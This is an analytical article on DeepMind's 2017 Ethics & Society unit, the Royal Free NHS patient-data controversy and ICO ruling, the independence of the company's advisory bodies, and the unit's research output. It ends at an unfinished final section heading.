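# DeepMind Ethics &amp; Society: the 2017 launch, the NHS data controversy and what became of the unit

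## The Royal Free ruling and the launch of the unit

DeepMind Ethics & Society was a research unit on the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI). DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, opened it in October 2017 with about eight staff and six unpaid outside advisers, whom the company called Fellows. On 3 July 2017, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had ruled that a London hospital trust broke the law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. The press immediately connected the two events, as in SiliconANGLE's headline *Following health data controversy, Google’s DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017).

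### The agreement, the app and the records

The Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust runs hospitals in Hampstead, Barnet and Enfield as part of the National Health Service (NHS), Britain's public health system. In 2015 a University College London project to detect acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, ended, and the trust and the university asked DeepMind to build a replacement. The fullest account of what followed is in *Prismall v Google UK*, a High Court decision by Williams (2023) on a claim that a patient later brought. The judge drew largely on written evidence from Cían Hughes, a doctor who had played a central part in developing DeepMind's app, and did not try to settle most of the points the two sides disputed.

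Google UK and the trust signed a two-year information sharing agreement on 29 September 2015. Its stated purpose was a platform called Patient Rescue, which would produce alerts for acute kidney injury and also "real time clinical analytics, detection, diagnosis and decision support" across a range of diagnoses and organ systems. The kidney alerts became a phone app, Streams. Google and DeepMind told the court that they never pursued the rest. The patient's side could not contradict them, though its barrister pointed out that the companies had given little detail about when or why they dropped the wider project.

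Streams ran on dedicated iPhones that only certain clinicians could use. When a blood or urine test came back, the software applied a standard NHS decision tree that looks for changes over time in the patient's level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. If the tree called for an alert, Streams sent one to the clinician's phone, along with access to the patient's history, which staff had until then pieced together from several hospital systems. None of this was machine learning, as Hughes said in evidence and Royal Free London said in its public statement on the testing.

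DeepMind was right that Streams contained no AI, but the app was a small part of the company's plans, which did include machine learning. On 27 October 2015 the companies applied to an NHS research ethics committee for approval of a study "using machine learning to improve prediction of acute kidney injury", and of patients' deterioration in general. The committee approved it two weeks later. According to Williams, the companies said that this approval belonged to the abandoned Patient Rescue project, and that they had undertaken to anonymise or pseudonymise any patient data before using it. In January 2016 DeepMind and the trust also signed a five-year memorandum of understanding about a much broader partnership, with the trust as "a key development site for future projects".

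In October 2015 the trust had its contractor switch a live data feed from the university to DeepMind. The trust also sent DeepMind a one-off batch of up to four years of older records. The agreement provided for five years, but much of the older material was unusable. The messages in the feed recorded admissions, discharges, ward transfers, tests and test results. They could include a patient's name, date of birth, address and ethnic origin, and sometimes a clinician's free-text notes. A separate set of codes covered past diagnoses and procedures. Some of the blood tests came from local GP clinics that used the trust's laboratory. Both sides accepted in court that nobody had asked the patients, told them or given them a chance to opt out.

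DeepMind announced the collaboration on 24 February 2016 as a project on kidney injury and did not indicate how much data it involved. *New Scientist* revealed the scale on 29 April. Google replied that it would not use the full scope of the agreement and was only developing a kidney app. Hal Hodson broke the story, according to ITPro's *Data guardian criticises DeepMind data sharing with NHS*. He then examined the deal at length with Julia Powles, a legal scholar at Cambridge.

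Powles and Hodson (2017), in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, compared the contract with the public statements. They found that nothing in the contract ruled out AI or kept the records separate from the other personal data that Google held. They did not doubt the sincerity of DeepMind's promise never to link the two, but the promise had little or no legal force. They also found that the only outside check before the transfer was a self-assessment form on computer security, and that the privacy impact assessment began nine days after the parties had signed. Hodson had broken the story himself, so he was hardly neutral, but the study's main point rests on the wording of the agreement, which the High Court later quoted in the same terms. The dates are less certain, since Powles and Hodson have the data flowing from 18 November 2015, some weeks later than in the judge's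 account.

### Why "direct care" mattered

Under the Data Protection Act 1998, the law then in force, a data controller decided why and how to process personal data, and a data processor handled the data on the controller's behalf. Most of the legal duties fell on the controller, which was also liable for damages if it broke the rules.

The agreement named the trust as controller and DeepMind as processor, but Powles and Hodson doubted that this was enough to determine DeepMind's legal role. They argued that the trust had hired DeepMind for expertise it lacked, and that DeepMind seemed to have considerable discretion over how it stored, structured and used the records. They compared the arrangement to an example in the ICO's guidance, in which a car rental company sets the general purpose of tracking its cars but the tracking firm uses its own secret knowledge to decide which data to collect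 and how to analyse them. The guidance treats such a firm as more than a processor. By that reasoning, DeepMind was arguably a joint controller and would have shared responsibility for the transfer with the trust.

Dame Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, who advised the government on the confidentiality of health records, had a milder version of this doubt. In an October 2016 letter to the Information Commissioner, *The Royal Free Hospital’s sharing of data with Google DeepMind* (2016), she observed that parts of the contract read like an agreement between two data controllers and so lacked some of the necessary controls. She planned to suggest that the trust consider taking the records back.

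Whoever the controller was, it needed a legal basis for using confidential records, and the trust relied on "direct care". Doctors and nurses routinely share identifiable information with one another without asking the patient, because someone who comes for treatment can reasonably expect it. This implied consent covers only that patient's care. Other uses require explicit consent or approval under a special statutory procedure, and the trust had neither for the 1.6 million records.

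One problem with the trust's position was its breadth. The trust said that acute kidney injury affected more than one in six inpatients. Powles and Hodson calculated from this that as many as five sixths might have no care relationship with DeepMind. They admitted that the fraction was very uncertain, since the app would monitor people who never fell ill. But the records also covered people who had never had the relevant blood test, and people who had left the hospital or died. If the possibility of a future kidney injury alone was enough to justify access, DeepMind could have claimed the records of every NHS patient.

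Caldicott objected to the timing, and her objection seems harder to answer. In late 2015 Streams was not being used to treat anybody. She told the trust in December 2016 that developing a technology is not direct care, even when the finished product will provide it (National Data Guardian, *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind*, 2016). On 20 February 2017 she wrote again, to the trust's medical director, Stephen Powis. *Google's controversial DeepMind deal for 1.6 million NHS patients' data* (Sulleyman, 2017) quotes her view that any part Streams played in care at that stage was "limited and secondary to the purpose of the data transfer", which was testing. Sky News obtained the letter in May, and newspapers reported that DeepMind had received the data on an "inappropriate legal basis". In her own words, quoted in Digital Health's *DeepMind Health received NHS data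 on inappropriate legal basis, says Dame Caldicott* (2017), she did not believe implied consent for direct care "was an appropriate legal basis".

The trust answered that no responsible hospital would put an untested system into use. Caldicott agreed that testing was needed but rejected the claim that patients had given implied consent to it. Her post had no statutory powers at the time, so she could only advise, and the decision was the ICO's.

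### The ruling of July 2017 and its aftermath

After an investigation of about a year, the ICO concluded that the trust had failed to comply with four of the Act's eight data protection principles. Digital Health published extracts from its letter:

- Principle One requires fair and lawful processing. Patients did not know what was happening, and the trust had no valid basis under the common law duty of confidence.
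- Principle Three requires data to be adequate, relevant and not excessive. The ICO thought 1.6 million records out of proportion to the test.
- Principle Six protects the rights of the people concerned. Patients who knew nothing of the arrangement could not object to it.
- Principle Seven requires technical and organisational safeguards, and these include proper contractual controls over a data processor.

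The ICO ruled against the trust because it had investigated the trust's compliance as data controller. It treated DeepMind as a processor, as the contract did, so Powles and Hodson's argument for joint responsibility did not affect the outcome. DeepMind avoided an adverse finding because of its legal role, not because the ICO had examined its conduct and cleared it.

The ICO did not fine the trust. It could impose up to £500,000, but only for a breach likely to cause "substantial damage or substantial distress", and in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017), the law firm A&O Shearman found it hard to see how this one could qualify. The ICO instead asked the trust for an undertaking, a formal promise to change its practices. The trust did not have to take the records back, but the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) explains that it had to establish a proper legal basis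 for the project, show how it would respect confidentiality in future trials, complete a privacy impact assessment and commission an outside audit.

DeepMind responded the same day with *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* (Suleyman and King, 2017). Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Dominic King, its clinical lead, stressed that the findings concerned the trust but also admitted mistakes by the company. They wrote that they had "underestimated the complexity of the NHS and of the rules around patient data". They had thought of Streams as a tool for clinicians and had neglected their accountability to patients and the public: "We got that wrong, and we need to do better." They called it a mistake to have kept quiet about the work in 2015 and said the first agreement should have been much more detailed. The improvements they listed included a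 fuller contract, which they had published, and a panel of nine Independent Reviewers for the health work.

In the later court case, the companies were less contrite and maintained that the ICO had misunderstood the testing. According to Hughes, DeepMind designed and developed Streams with invented records, and real records were used only between December 2015 and December 2016, when clinicians at the trust compared the app's results with their own diagnoses. All the transferred records were in the system by then, but he estimated that the clinicians opened those of only 200 to 300 patients. Williams did not decide whether Hughes was right. If he was, far fewer than 1.6 million people had their records read, but it is also harder to explain why DeepMind needed to hold the rest so early.

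The trust's auditors, the law firm Linklaters, concluded in May 2018 that its use of Streams was lawful. Caldicott objected to their reasoning on confidentiality in a letter from the National Data Guardian (2018), but in July 2019 the ICO said it had no outstanding concerns. Andrew Prismall, a former patient, sued Google and DeepMind in 2022 for misuse of private information on behalf of everyone whose records were in the data. The High Court threw out the claim in May 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal on 11 December 2024. A claim brought for a whole group in this way must succeed even for the member with the weakest case, whom UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024) calls the "lowest common denominator" claimant. ICLR's case history, *Prismall v Google UK Ltd*, ends with the appeal decision, and no court has ruled on whether the transfer wronged any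 particular patient.

### The launch

DeepMind announced the unit on its website on 3 October 2017. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, Legassick and Harding (2017) said it aimed to get the people who build AI to "put ethics into practice" and to prepare society for the effects of AI, so that society could steer them to everyone's benefit. Their premise was that all uses of AI should remain under meaningful human control and serve socially beneficial purposes. The unit would conduct its own research and fund research elsewhere, involving the humanities, the social sciences and civil society. Their post does not mention the Royal Free, the ICO or patient data.

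The two authors were the unit's co-leads. Verity Harding had been a special adviser to Nick Clegg when he was deputy prime minister, and then a policy manager at Google. Sean Legassick was a technology consultant who, according to AI Business' *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group*, had already advised DeepMind on policy. WIRED's launch story, *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move*, reported that the unit had around eight staff and aimed to have about 25 within twelve months. It also reported that the unit had been in development for 18 months, which would mean work began around April 2016, the month of the *New Scientist* report. The unit was separate from the Independent Reviewers and from an ethics board that DeepMind had secured when Google bought it.

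The unit's research was to fall into six areas, according to Telecompaper's *Google's DeepMind starts new, open, ethics unit*. IBTimes UK mentioned governance and accountability. The Verge's launch story, reposted as *Deepmind ai ethics society research group* (2017), mentioned bias in AI systems, the economic impact of automation and the need for intelligent machines to share human moral values. Accountability had been a large part of the trouble at the Royal Free, but the other subjects went well beyond the issues a hospital contract could raise.

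The unit also adopted five principles for its own work, drawn up with the Fellows, other academics and civil society groups. According to Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society*, research should benefit society and be rigorous and evidence-based, transparent and open, diverse and interdisciplinary, and collaborative and inclusive. These principles cover how research is conducted, but not which products DeepMind may build or which data it may accept. The Verge's *Deepmind ai ethics society research group* also named two academic partners, the AI Now Institute at New York University and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and reported that the first publications were due in early 2018.

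Most reports of the launch mentioned only some of the Fellows. The New York Post's *Google creates ethics team to stop our future robot overlords* (2017) lists all six but mistakenly calls Nick Bostrom a physicist. He was a philosopher at Oxford, known for his work on risks to human survival. Diane Coyle was an economist at the University of Manchester. Edward Felten specialized in computer science and public affairs at Princeton. Christiana Figueres was a diplomat and an authority on climate change. James Manyika was a senior partner at the consultancy McKinsey and chaired its research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute. Jeffrey Sachs, an economist, was a senior adviser to the United Nations.

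## Independence: who could speak, who set the agenda and who could stop a project

Legassick and Harding introduced the Fellows as "a respected group of independent thinkers". Critics immediately questioned whether advisers to a company's own unit could be independent, and they sometimes confused DeepMind's various bodies. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* originally suggested that it was unclear who reviewed the ethics of the NHS work. Quartz later deleted the sentence and pointed readers to the Independent Reviewers. Three bodies brought in outsiders: the Fellows, the Independent Reviewers and the ethics board that Google had promised in 2014.

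Independence also has several parts, and an adviser can have some without the others. The table lists each part as a question, with the answer for each body as far as anyone outside the company could tell.

| Part of independence | Fellows | Independent Reviewers | Ethics board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment: who chooses the members and can dismiss them? | DeepMind | DeepMind | Unknown |
| Funding: who pays for the members' time and work? | Unpaid | Unpaid until 2018, with a budget from DeepMind; then a small fee | Unknown |
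| Speech: may members criticise the company without its permission? | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Agenda: who decides what the body examines? | DeepMind, with the Fellows' advice | The panel, within DeepMind's health work | Unknown, with a focus on artificial general intelligence |
| Access: can members see internal documents and systems? | No announced right | Yes, including unredacted contracts | Unknown |
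| Publication: do the findings reach the public? | Yes, for the unit's research | Yes, in annual reports | No |
| Power to stop a project: does a negative verdict bind the company? | No, advice only | No, recommendations only | Unknown |

### What the Fellows could do

The six Fellows, who came from outside DeepMind, had the most freedom to speak. They were unpaid and signed no non-disclosure agreements. Diane Coyle, one of the Fellows, said in *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move* that there was "no constraining agreement" and that she could say what she liked about anything. The unit's researchers, by contrast, were DeepMind employees.

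Coyle described her role as reviewing research, taking part in workshops and giving feedback. The unit used stronger terms, saying the Fellows would help provide "oversight" of its research strategy. But none of the tasks Coyle listed would have let a Fellow choose a research topic, demand an internal document or delay a product. The Fellows had helped write the unit's principles, and after that their influence depended on whether the staff listened to them.

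The unit also planned to fund research at other institutions. DeepMind promised always to disclose that it had funded a piece of work, but said it might sometimes keep the amount secret. This is hard to reconcile with the unit's principle of openness, which extended to funding arrangements, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* (2017). The amount matters because a university centre that gets half its salaries from DeepMind has much more to lose by annoying the company than one that gets a few thousand pounds for a workshop.

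### The objections at the launch

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which advises on ethical questions in biology and medicine, objected to the unit's position inside the company. Its blog post *Artificial intelligence, ethics and public confidence* (2023) is dated August 2023, but it describes the launch as having happened in recent days and clearly comes from October 2017. The trade association techUK had just called for an independent expert body on AI and data, with the Council as a possible model. The Council's blogger expected DeepMind's unit to be an important source of knowledge, but thought a unit inside a Google company would lack the independence that public confidence required. The blogger looked instead to the Royal Society and the British Academy, whose partners included the Nuffield Foundation. The Council was not entirely disinterested, because the Foundation also helped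 to fund it.

Still, the objection seems right to me within its limits, and Coyle did not answer it when she defended the unit. She said that people could be "too cynical" about Google's ownership, and that she thought DeepMind sincerely wanted to do good research. She may well have been right about that, but even a sincere unit would have depended on the company for its budget and existence.

Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch asked who was paying for the unit, and how a company that hoped to profit from AI could fund impartial research into its ethics, according to Silicon Republic's summary of her article. Nick Bostrom, another of the Fellows, had a reasonable answer to this kind of worry. He told WIRED that a single voice on these questions would be concerning, whether it came from a company, a government or an academic, but that many groups were working on them. His answer holds only if the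 other groups do not depend on the same money. This is another reason the undisclosed sums mattered, since Quartz counted nine partner institutions at the launch.

Quartz complained instead that there was no indication the unit would look at DeepMind's own work. Mustafa Suleyman's plans partly addressed this. He wanted specialists on bias, autonomous weapons and other subjects to sit with DeepMind's researchers and software developers and give them feedback. That could have changed what the company built, but the feedback would have been private, so nobody outside could have known whether the developers acted on it.

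The same plan raised the worry that a Google company would take scarce researchers in-house. Coyle replied that universities reward people for staying within one discipline, which made it hard to start an interdisciplinary forum there. Suleyman argued that engineers do not learn new ways of thinking from a paper published somewhere else, and also called for ten times more academic work on the subject. A unit of 25 people was too small to empty many university departments. Neither reply addressed the more serious risk that people who might have criticised DeepMind from outside would become its employees.

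### The ethics board

Lomas also wanted DeepMind to name the members of the older ethics board, or at least explain why it would not. The Guardian had complained of the same secrecy. TechCentral.ie quoted the newspaper's reports that DeepMind would not even confirm the board had officially met.

Suleyman replied that the board had some outside members, had been "reasonably successful" and dealt with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the broad abilities of a human. He expected the questions AGI raised to unfold over ten, twenty or thirty years. His answer explains why DeepMind wanted another body for nearer problems, but not why the board had to be secret.

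According to *Supremacy by Parmy Olson* (2025), a reader's summary of Olson's book *Supremacy*, DeepMind made its sale to Google conditional on the board and a ban on military uses of its work, and Google agreed to the board but soon abandoned the idea.

That is hard to reconcile with Suleyman's description of a working body in October 2017, though a reader's summary is weak evidence against the account of someone who was there. Silicon Republic, again relying on the Guardian, reported that the board first met in early 2016. Without a list of members or a published decision, outsiders could not check whether the board could have stopped anything.

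### The Independent Reviewers

The Independent Reviewers are a better test, because they had much of what the unit's critics were asking for. Sources disagree about when they were appointed. DeepMind (2017) stressed in its response to the ICO ruling that it had invited them "long before any regulatory or media criticism". The Science Media Centre, which organises briefings for journalists, dated the invitation to June 2016, after the *New Scientist* story. The reviewers wrote that DeepMind announced the panel together with its health division, DeepMind Health, in February 2016. The announcement probably did come in February, but that was only about two months before the story, and DeepMind had been receiving the patient records since the previous autumn.

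Suleyman personally chose the nine members. None had worked with him before, and he said he wanted people who would "yell at us". They elected Julian Huppert, a former Member of Parliament, as chair. In its first annual report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) described unusually generous terms. The members could speak to the press whenever they wished, set their own agenda, and had only to publish a report each year. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, whom they could hire without its approval. They spent £59,315, and DeepMind increased the budget when they asked. Hetan Shah, the executive director of the Royal Statistical Society, urged other companies to follow the example.

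The reviewers read the contracts without redactions and sent a security firm into DeepMind's data centre. The firm found eleven weaknesses across the systems it tested, one of medium severity and the rest low. But after a press briefing, Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* reported that the reviewers did not seem entirely sure how the company applied AI to health records.

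More importantly, the reviewers' remit covered DeepMind but not the hospital trust. They commissioned a legal opinion, which concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor and found no evidence that it had breached confidence. Any legal fault in the transfer of records was therefore the trust's, and the reviewers declined to comment on it. The outsiders with the best view of DeepMind thus left the central legal question about the 1.6 million records to the regulator. They did criticise the original agreement as unclear, and their lawyer thought DeepMind had done too little to calm fears that Google would combine the records with its other data. Suleyman and King (2017) welcomed the findings in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* on 5 July, two days after the ICO ruling.

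In its second, more searching report, in June 2018, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) praised the company's work with patients, which had improved a great deal in a year, but could not say how DeepMind Health intended to make money. The reviewers worried that hospitals might become locked into the company's systems, although its use of open technical standards reassured them somewhat. They also pointed to a promise on the company's website that data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", when a breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud service. They thought the service secure but wanted DeepMind to explain what the promise meant.

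The reviewers' main concern was Alphabet. DeepMind Health had made commitments that went further than the law required, and the reviewers asked what would happen to these commitments if Alphabet gave different orders or a new chief executive took over: "could this all be ended?" They recommended that the company find ways to make such commitments last. King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, replied that contracts already bound DeepMind to use patient data only on the hospitals' instructions. This was a good answer about the data, but it didn't cover the commitments outside the contracts, which the reviewers had asked about. Their worry about a change of leadership was realistic. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, gave up the chief executive's post in August 2026.

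The reviewers' terms also changed in 2018. They had worked unpaid "as a marker of independence", but found that this favoured people whose employers would donate their time. They had considered asking a foundation to pay them, which would have been more independent, but doubted that a third party would want to save DeepMind money. They settled on a fee of £6,157 a year from DeepMind. They also agreed to give the company five working days' notice of anything they published outside the annual report, which gave it time to respond but no veto. The new rule on appointments seems more troubling, because it let an executive of the company under review turn down a critic. The chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new reviewers, but DeepMind's head of applied AI would make the final decision.

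### The move to Google and the end of the panel

On 13 November 2018, five months after the second report, Hassabis, Suleyman and King announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. They wanted the app to become "an AI-powered assistant for nurses and doctors everywhere". Staff who worked on Streams and on clinical evaluations would move to a new business, Google Health, while medical researchers stayed at DeepMind. Research Professional News reported that the panel would be wound up as a result.

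DeepMind explained in Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* that the panel focused on the UK and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business. This is plausible for the business Google hoped to build, but less convincing for the one it took over, which served British hospitals. When Google completed the transfer on 18 September 2019, it kept the work with the Royal Free, Imperial College Healthcare and Taunton and Somerset trusts, according to Fierce Biotech's *DeepMind's health team makes the jump to Google*. Medical Device Network noted that Google had announced no plans to set up a similar panel or publish its NHS contracts, as DeepMind had done.

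Huppert, who had stepped down as chair by then, said in BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data* that he was confident Google would handle the data judiciously, because the hospitals still controlled it. Privacy advocates called the transfer a breach of public trust. Huppert was right that the contracts still protected the data, but the panel's job had been to check more than the contracts.

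The reorganisation is enough to explain why DeepMind closed the panel. The closure need not have been meant to silence the reviewers, who had already published their criticisms. They could say whatever they liked about DeepMind, but they could not stop the company from transferring the work they reviewed to Google and ending their role. The Fellows were in an even weaker position, with neither a budget nor a guaranteed annual report.

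### James Manyika's later post

James Manyika's career raises a different difficulty, because he was one of the six outside advisers and later became a senior executive at Google, which owned DeepMind. When he became a Fellow, he worked for McKinsey, which a few months earlier had joined the Partnership on AI, an industry body that DeepMind helped to found. By April 2023 he was Google's senior vice president of technology and society. Alba and Love (2023), in *Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams*, reported that he would also take over Google Research, whose work included responsible AI.

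Manyika's move shows that an unpaid adviser without a non-disclosure agreement could still go on to work for the company. Hoping for a job gives an adviser a reason to be gentle, but nothing suggests that Manyika had such hopes in 2017 or softened his advice because of them. The 2023 report came more than five years after the launch, and as chairman of McKinsey's research arm he was an obvious candidate for a senior post at a technology company anyway. Judging whether he was less critical than the other five Fellows would require comparing their advice, but the unit had promised to publish its research, not its advisers' comments.

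## The charge of ethics washing, tested against the unit's output

The Register mocked the launch in its headline, writing that DeepMind "now has an ethics unit", "which may have helped when it ate 1 ...". Some critics thought the unit existed mainly to improve DeepMind's image, a charge that scholars now call ethics washing.

Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, reviewed the small academic literature on ethics washing. They found that the definitions share a structure, in which an organisation signals a commitment to ethics but its intentions or behaviour fall short. They based their own definition on behaviour because outsiders can observe it. Critics of technology companies usually add that the company uses ethics work to improve its reputation or avoid outside constraint, without changing what it does.

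If ethics washing is judged by a company's behaviour, the sincerity of its ethics staff does not rebut the charge. Biddle and colleagues describe "symbolic" ethics offices whose members may be well-intentioned and give thoughtful advice that changes nothing. A company might also open an ethics unit purely to look good and find that the unit changes its products anyway. A claim about DeepMind's motives therefore needs different evidence from a claim about the unit's effects.

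Ethics washing also differs from ordinary public relations, which may be accurate and need not claim that a company is ethical. Self-regulation, in which a company writes its own rules, can constrain the company if it follows them even when they go against its interests. But self-regulation and ethics washing can overlap. In *Big Tech’s Capitalization of AI Ethics* (2024), Parviainen discusses scholars who think technology companies promote ethics partly to fend off new laws.

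Set out as an argument, the charge against DeepMind has four premises:

1. DeepMind needed to repair its reputation, and created the unit for that purpose.
2. The unit had no authority over products.
3. The unit's work changed none of the company's decisions.
4. The unit took the place of outside constraint.

Under the behavioural definition, the claims to test are DeepMind's own: that the unit would help technologists put ethics into practice and help society direct the effects of AI. DeepMind never claimed that the unit could block a product, so the lack of a veto does not by itself make the unit a sham.

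### What the dates show about motive

DeepMind needed to repair its reputation after the Royal Free ruling. WIRED suggested at the launch that the unit might spot similar problems and tackle them publicly.

The dates don't fit the simplest version of the story, in which the ruling led DeepMind to create an ethics unit. *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move* reports 18 months of preparation, which would put the start in early April 2016. That is fifteen months before the ruling, several months before Caldicott's letters and about three weeks before the *New Scientist* story. The campaign group medConfidential complained to the ICO only after that story and the coverage that followed, according to its *Google DeepMind unlawfully copied the medical records of 1.6 million NHS patients*.

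If WIRED's figure is right, the ruling cannot have prompted the unit's creation. The *New Scientist* story still could have, because "18 months" is a round number and planning that began in May 2016 would fit it almost as well. The figure presumably came from DeepMind, which had a reason to prefer an early date. Even if the idea came first, the controversy may have brought the unit more money, more staff or a quicker launch.

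Mustafa Suleyman, however, told WIRED that the idea came from his seven or eight years as an activist before DeepMind, when he founded a telephone counselling service for young Muslims and advised Ken Livingstone, then Mayor of London. His account is flattering, but the ethics board promised in 2014 suggests that DeepMind's interest in ethics predated its work with the NHS. Diane Coyle thought the company was sincere and said that "if a lot more companies did it we'd be in a better place".

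A founder can care about ethics and also want better press, so outsiders probably can't settle the question of motive. Nick Bostrom proposed a more practical standard in the same article, saying that over time people should give more attention and respect "to those that actually produce useful research".

### What the unit promised and what it delivered

The plan for about 25 staff within a year is the hardest promise to check, because DeepMind does not appear to have published a later headcount.

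The unit was also supposed to start publishing in early 2018. One of the first reports to carry its name came from a partner, the Royal Society for the encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce (RSA), a London charity. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Balaram, Greenham and Leonard thanked DeepMind's Ethics & Society programme for its "generous support". Their report used a survey from mid-April, so it missed the early 2018 target by at least a few weeks. The best-known papers by DeepMind's own researchers followed between 2019 and 2021. They are free to read online, as the unit had promised, but outsiders cannot know whether it published everything it wrote.

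DeepMind funded outside work through "unrestricted financial grants to several universities", according to *Safety and Ethics*, an undated page on its old website that gives neither the universities' names nor the amounts. An unrestricted grant lets the university decide how to spend the money, which partly answers the fear that DeepMind would buy convenient conclusions.

It does not answer the objection that Parviainen takes from Thao Phan and colleagues, who describe a "virtue economy" in which technology companies buy ethical credibility from university researchers. The researchers may be free to criticise their sponsor, and that freedom is part of what makes them worth funding. Parviainen acknowledges that both sides can gain, but reports that many researchers doubt they can ever be entirely independent if they take company money.

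Soon after its launch, the unit hosted a discussion of AI's benefits and harms at WIRED's festival in November 2017. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher known for exposing errors in facial recognition, gave the opening talk, on algorithmic bias, according to MIT Media Lab's *Poet of Code @ WIRED Festival UK*. The Royal Society (2017) announced a series of public lectures with the unit for 2018, on AI research and how companies and public institutions should respond to it.

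The RSA's citizens' jury was more ambitious, because it asked the public for answers. A market research firm recruited between 25 and 29 people who broadly reflected the population of England and Wales. Over four days in 2018 they heard from experts and considered one question: "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use automated decision systems?" These are computer systems that make or inform decisions about a person or business. The jurors discussed their use in recruitment, healthcare and criminal justice.

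DeepMind commissioned and paid for the jury but had no part in designing or running it, according to the RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology* (2019). The project's nine-member advisory board included nobody from DeepMind. The RSA also admitted weaknesses, including that later sessions took place weeks or months after the first and that RSA staff wrote the summaries of the discussions, although the jurors could correct them.

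The jury's conclusions did not flatter its sponsor. Jurors broadly supported AI in the NHS because they trusted the health service, but they worried that data collected for training might be used in decisions on insurance claims. They wanted organisations to collect no more data than they needed and to share only fully anonymised data. The Royal Free transfer would have failed both conditions. Any version of Streams would have failed the second, since a clinician has to know whose kidneys are failing. The anonymity rule was probably too strict for such an app, but a company looking only for praise would not have wanted to pay for these conclusions.

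### Four papers and their connection to the unit

It is harder to say which research belongs to the unit. An episode of DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019) introduced Verity Harding as the unit's co-lead, but William Isaac and Silvia Chiappa only as research scientists. DeepMind researchers working on ethics wrote the four papers below, one of them with an Oxford co-author, but crediting all four to the unit would be generous.

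Chiappa and Isaac's *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) is about how to tell whether a dataset is unfair. A causal Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show what influences what. Suppose a university admits fewer women than men. One arrow might run directly from gender to admission, which would be discrimination. Another path might run from gender through choice of department to admission, because women apply more often to departments with few places. That path may be fair if the women chose freely, but not if the university cut places in certain departments because women preferred them. A statistical comparison of admission rates cannot distinguish these cases.

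Chiappa and Isaac applied the idea to COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Julia Angwin and her colleagues at ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool labelled black people high-risk far more often than white people. The tool's makers replied that a given score meant roughly the same risk for both groups. Chiappa and Isaac argued that neither measure could settle the dispute, because the underlying arrest data might already reflect unfair treatment, such as heavier policing of black neighbourhoods. Legassick and Harding had cited Angwin's study in their launch post, so this was the kind of question the unit had promised to study. Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim later set out a general toolkit for such analysis in *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2024).

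In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, asked what it would mean to align AI with human values. An AI system could follow a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values, and these can conflict. People may want things that harm them, and a system that serves one user perfectly may harm everybody else. Gabriel therefore favoured aligning AI with principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. He did not think this required discovering the true morality first.

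He considered three ways of finding them. The first was to look for values that many cultures already share, such as human rights. The second was to ask what people would choose behind the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows what position they will occupy in society. The third was to combine people's views through voting or a similar procedure. Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and others later tested the veil in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023). Participants who did not know their position in a group were more likely to choose an AI assistant that helped the worst-off member.

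Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and Isaac were more critical of the industry in *Decolonial AI* (2020). Mohamed was a senior machine-learning researcher at DeepMind and Png was at Oxford. The three argued that the history of colonialism helps to explain who benefits from AI and who is harmed by it. Their examples included poorly paid workers who label training data, and companies that test systems in countries with weak legal protection before using them elsewhere. They wanted AI developers to learn from the people affected instead of assuming that only rich countries have expertise to share. Mohamed, Isaac, Gabriel and other researchers later wrote *Power to the People?* (2022), which examined how communities can take part in developing AI and how companies can misuse their participation.

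The most practical of the four was *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), by Weidinger and a large group at DeepMind. It has the clearest connection to the unit, because Sean Legassick, the other co-lead, was one of its authors. They described 21 risks in six groups:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxic language
- leaks of private or dangerous information
- misinformation
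- malicious use
- harms from interacting with a system that seems human
- harms to jobs, the environment and people without access to the technology

DeepMind published the paper alongside its own large language model, Gopher. Weidinger and colleagues developed the list further in 2022. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), they argued that testing a model alone is not enough, because many harms depend on how people use it and on its effects on society.

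By Bostrom's standard, this is a respectable body of work. None of the papers reads like an advertisement, and *Decolonial AI* criticises practices that large technology companies profit from. The research also helped Google's image. In a 2024 presentation, Google DeepMind listed the language-model paper as an example of its responsible research. Google Workspace's *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants with Iason Gabriel* (2025) listed Google's new AI assistant products before discussing the ethics of such assistants. These uses don't make the research worse, but they aren't evidence that it changed the products.

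### Did the research change any decisions?

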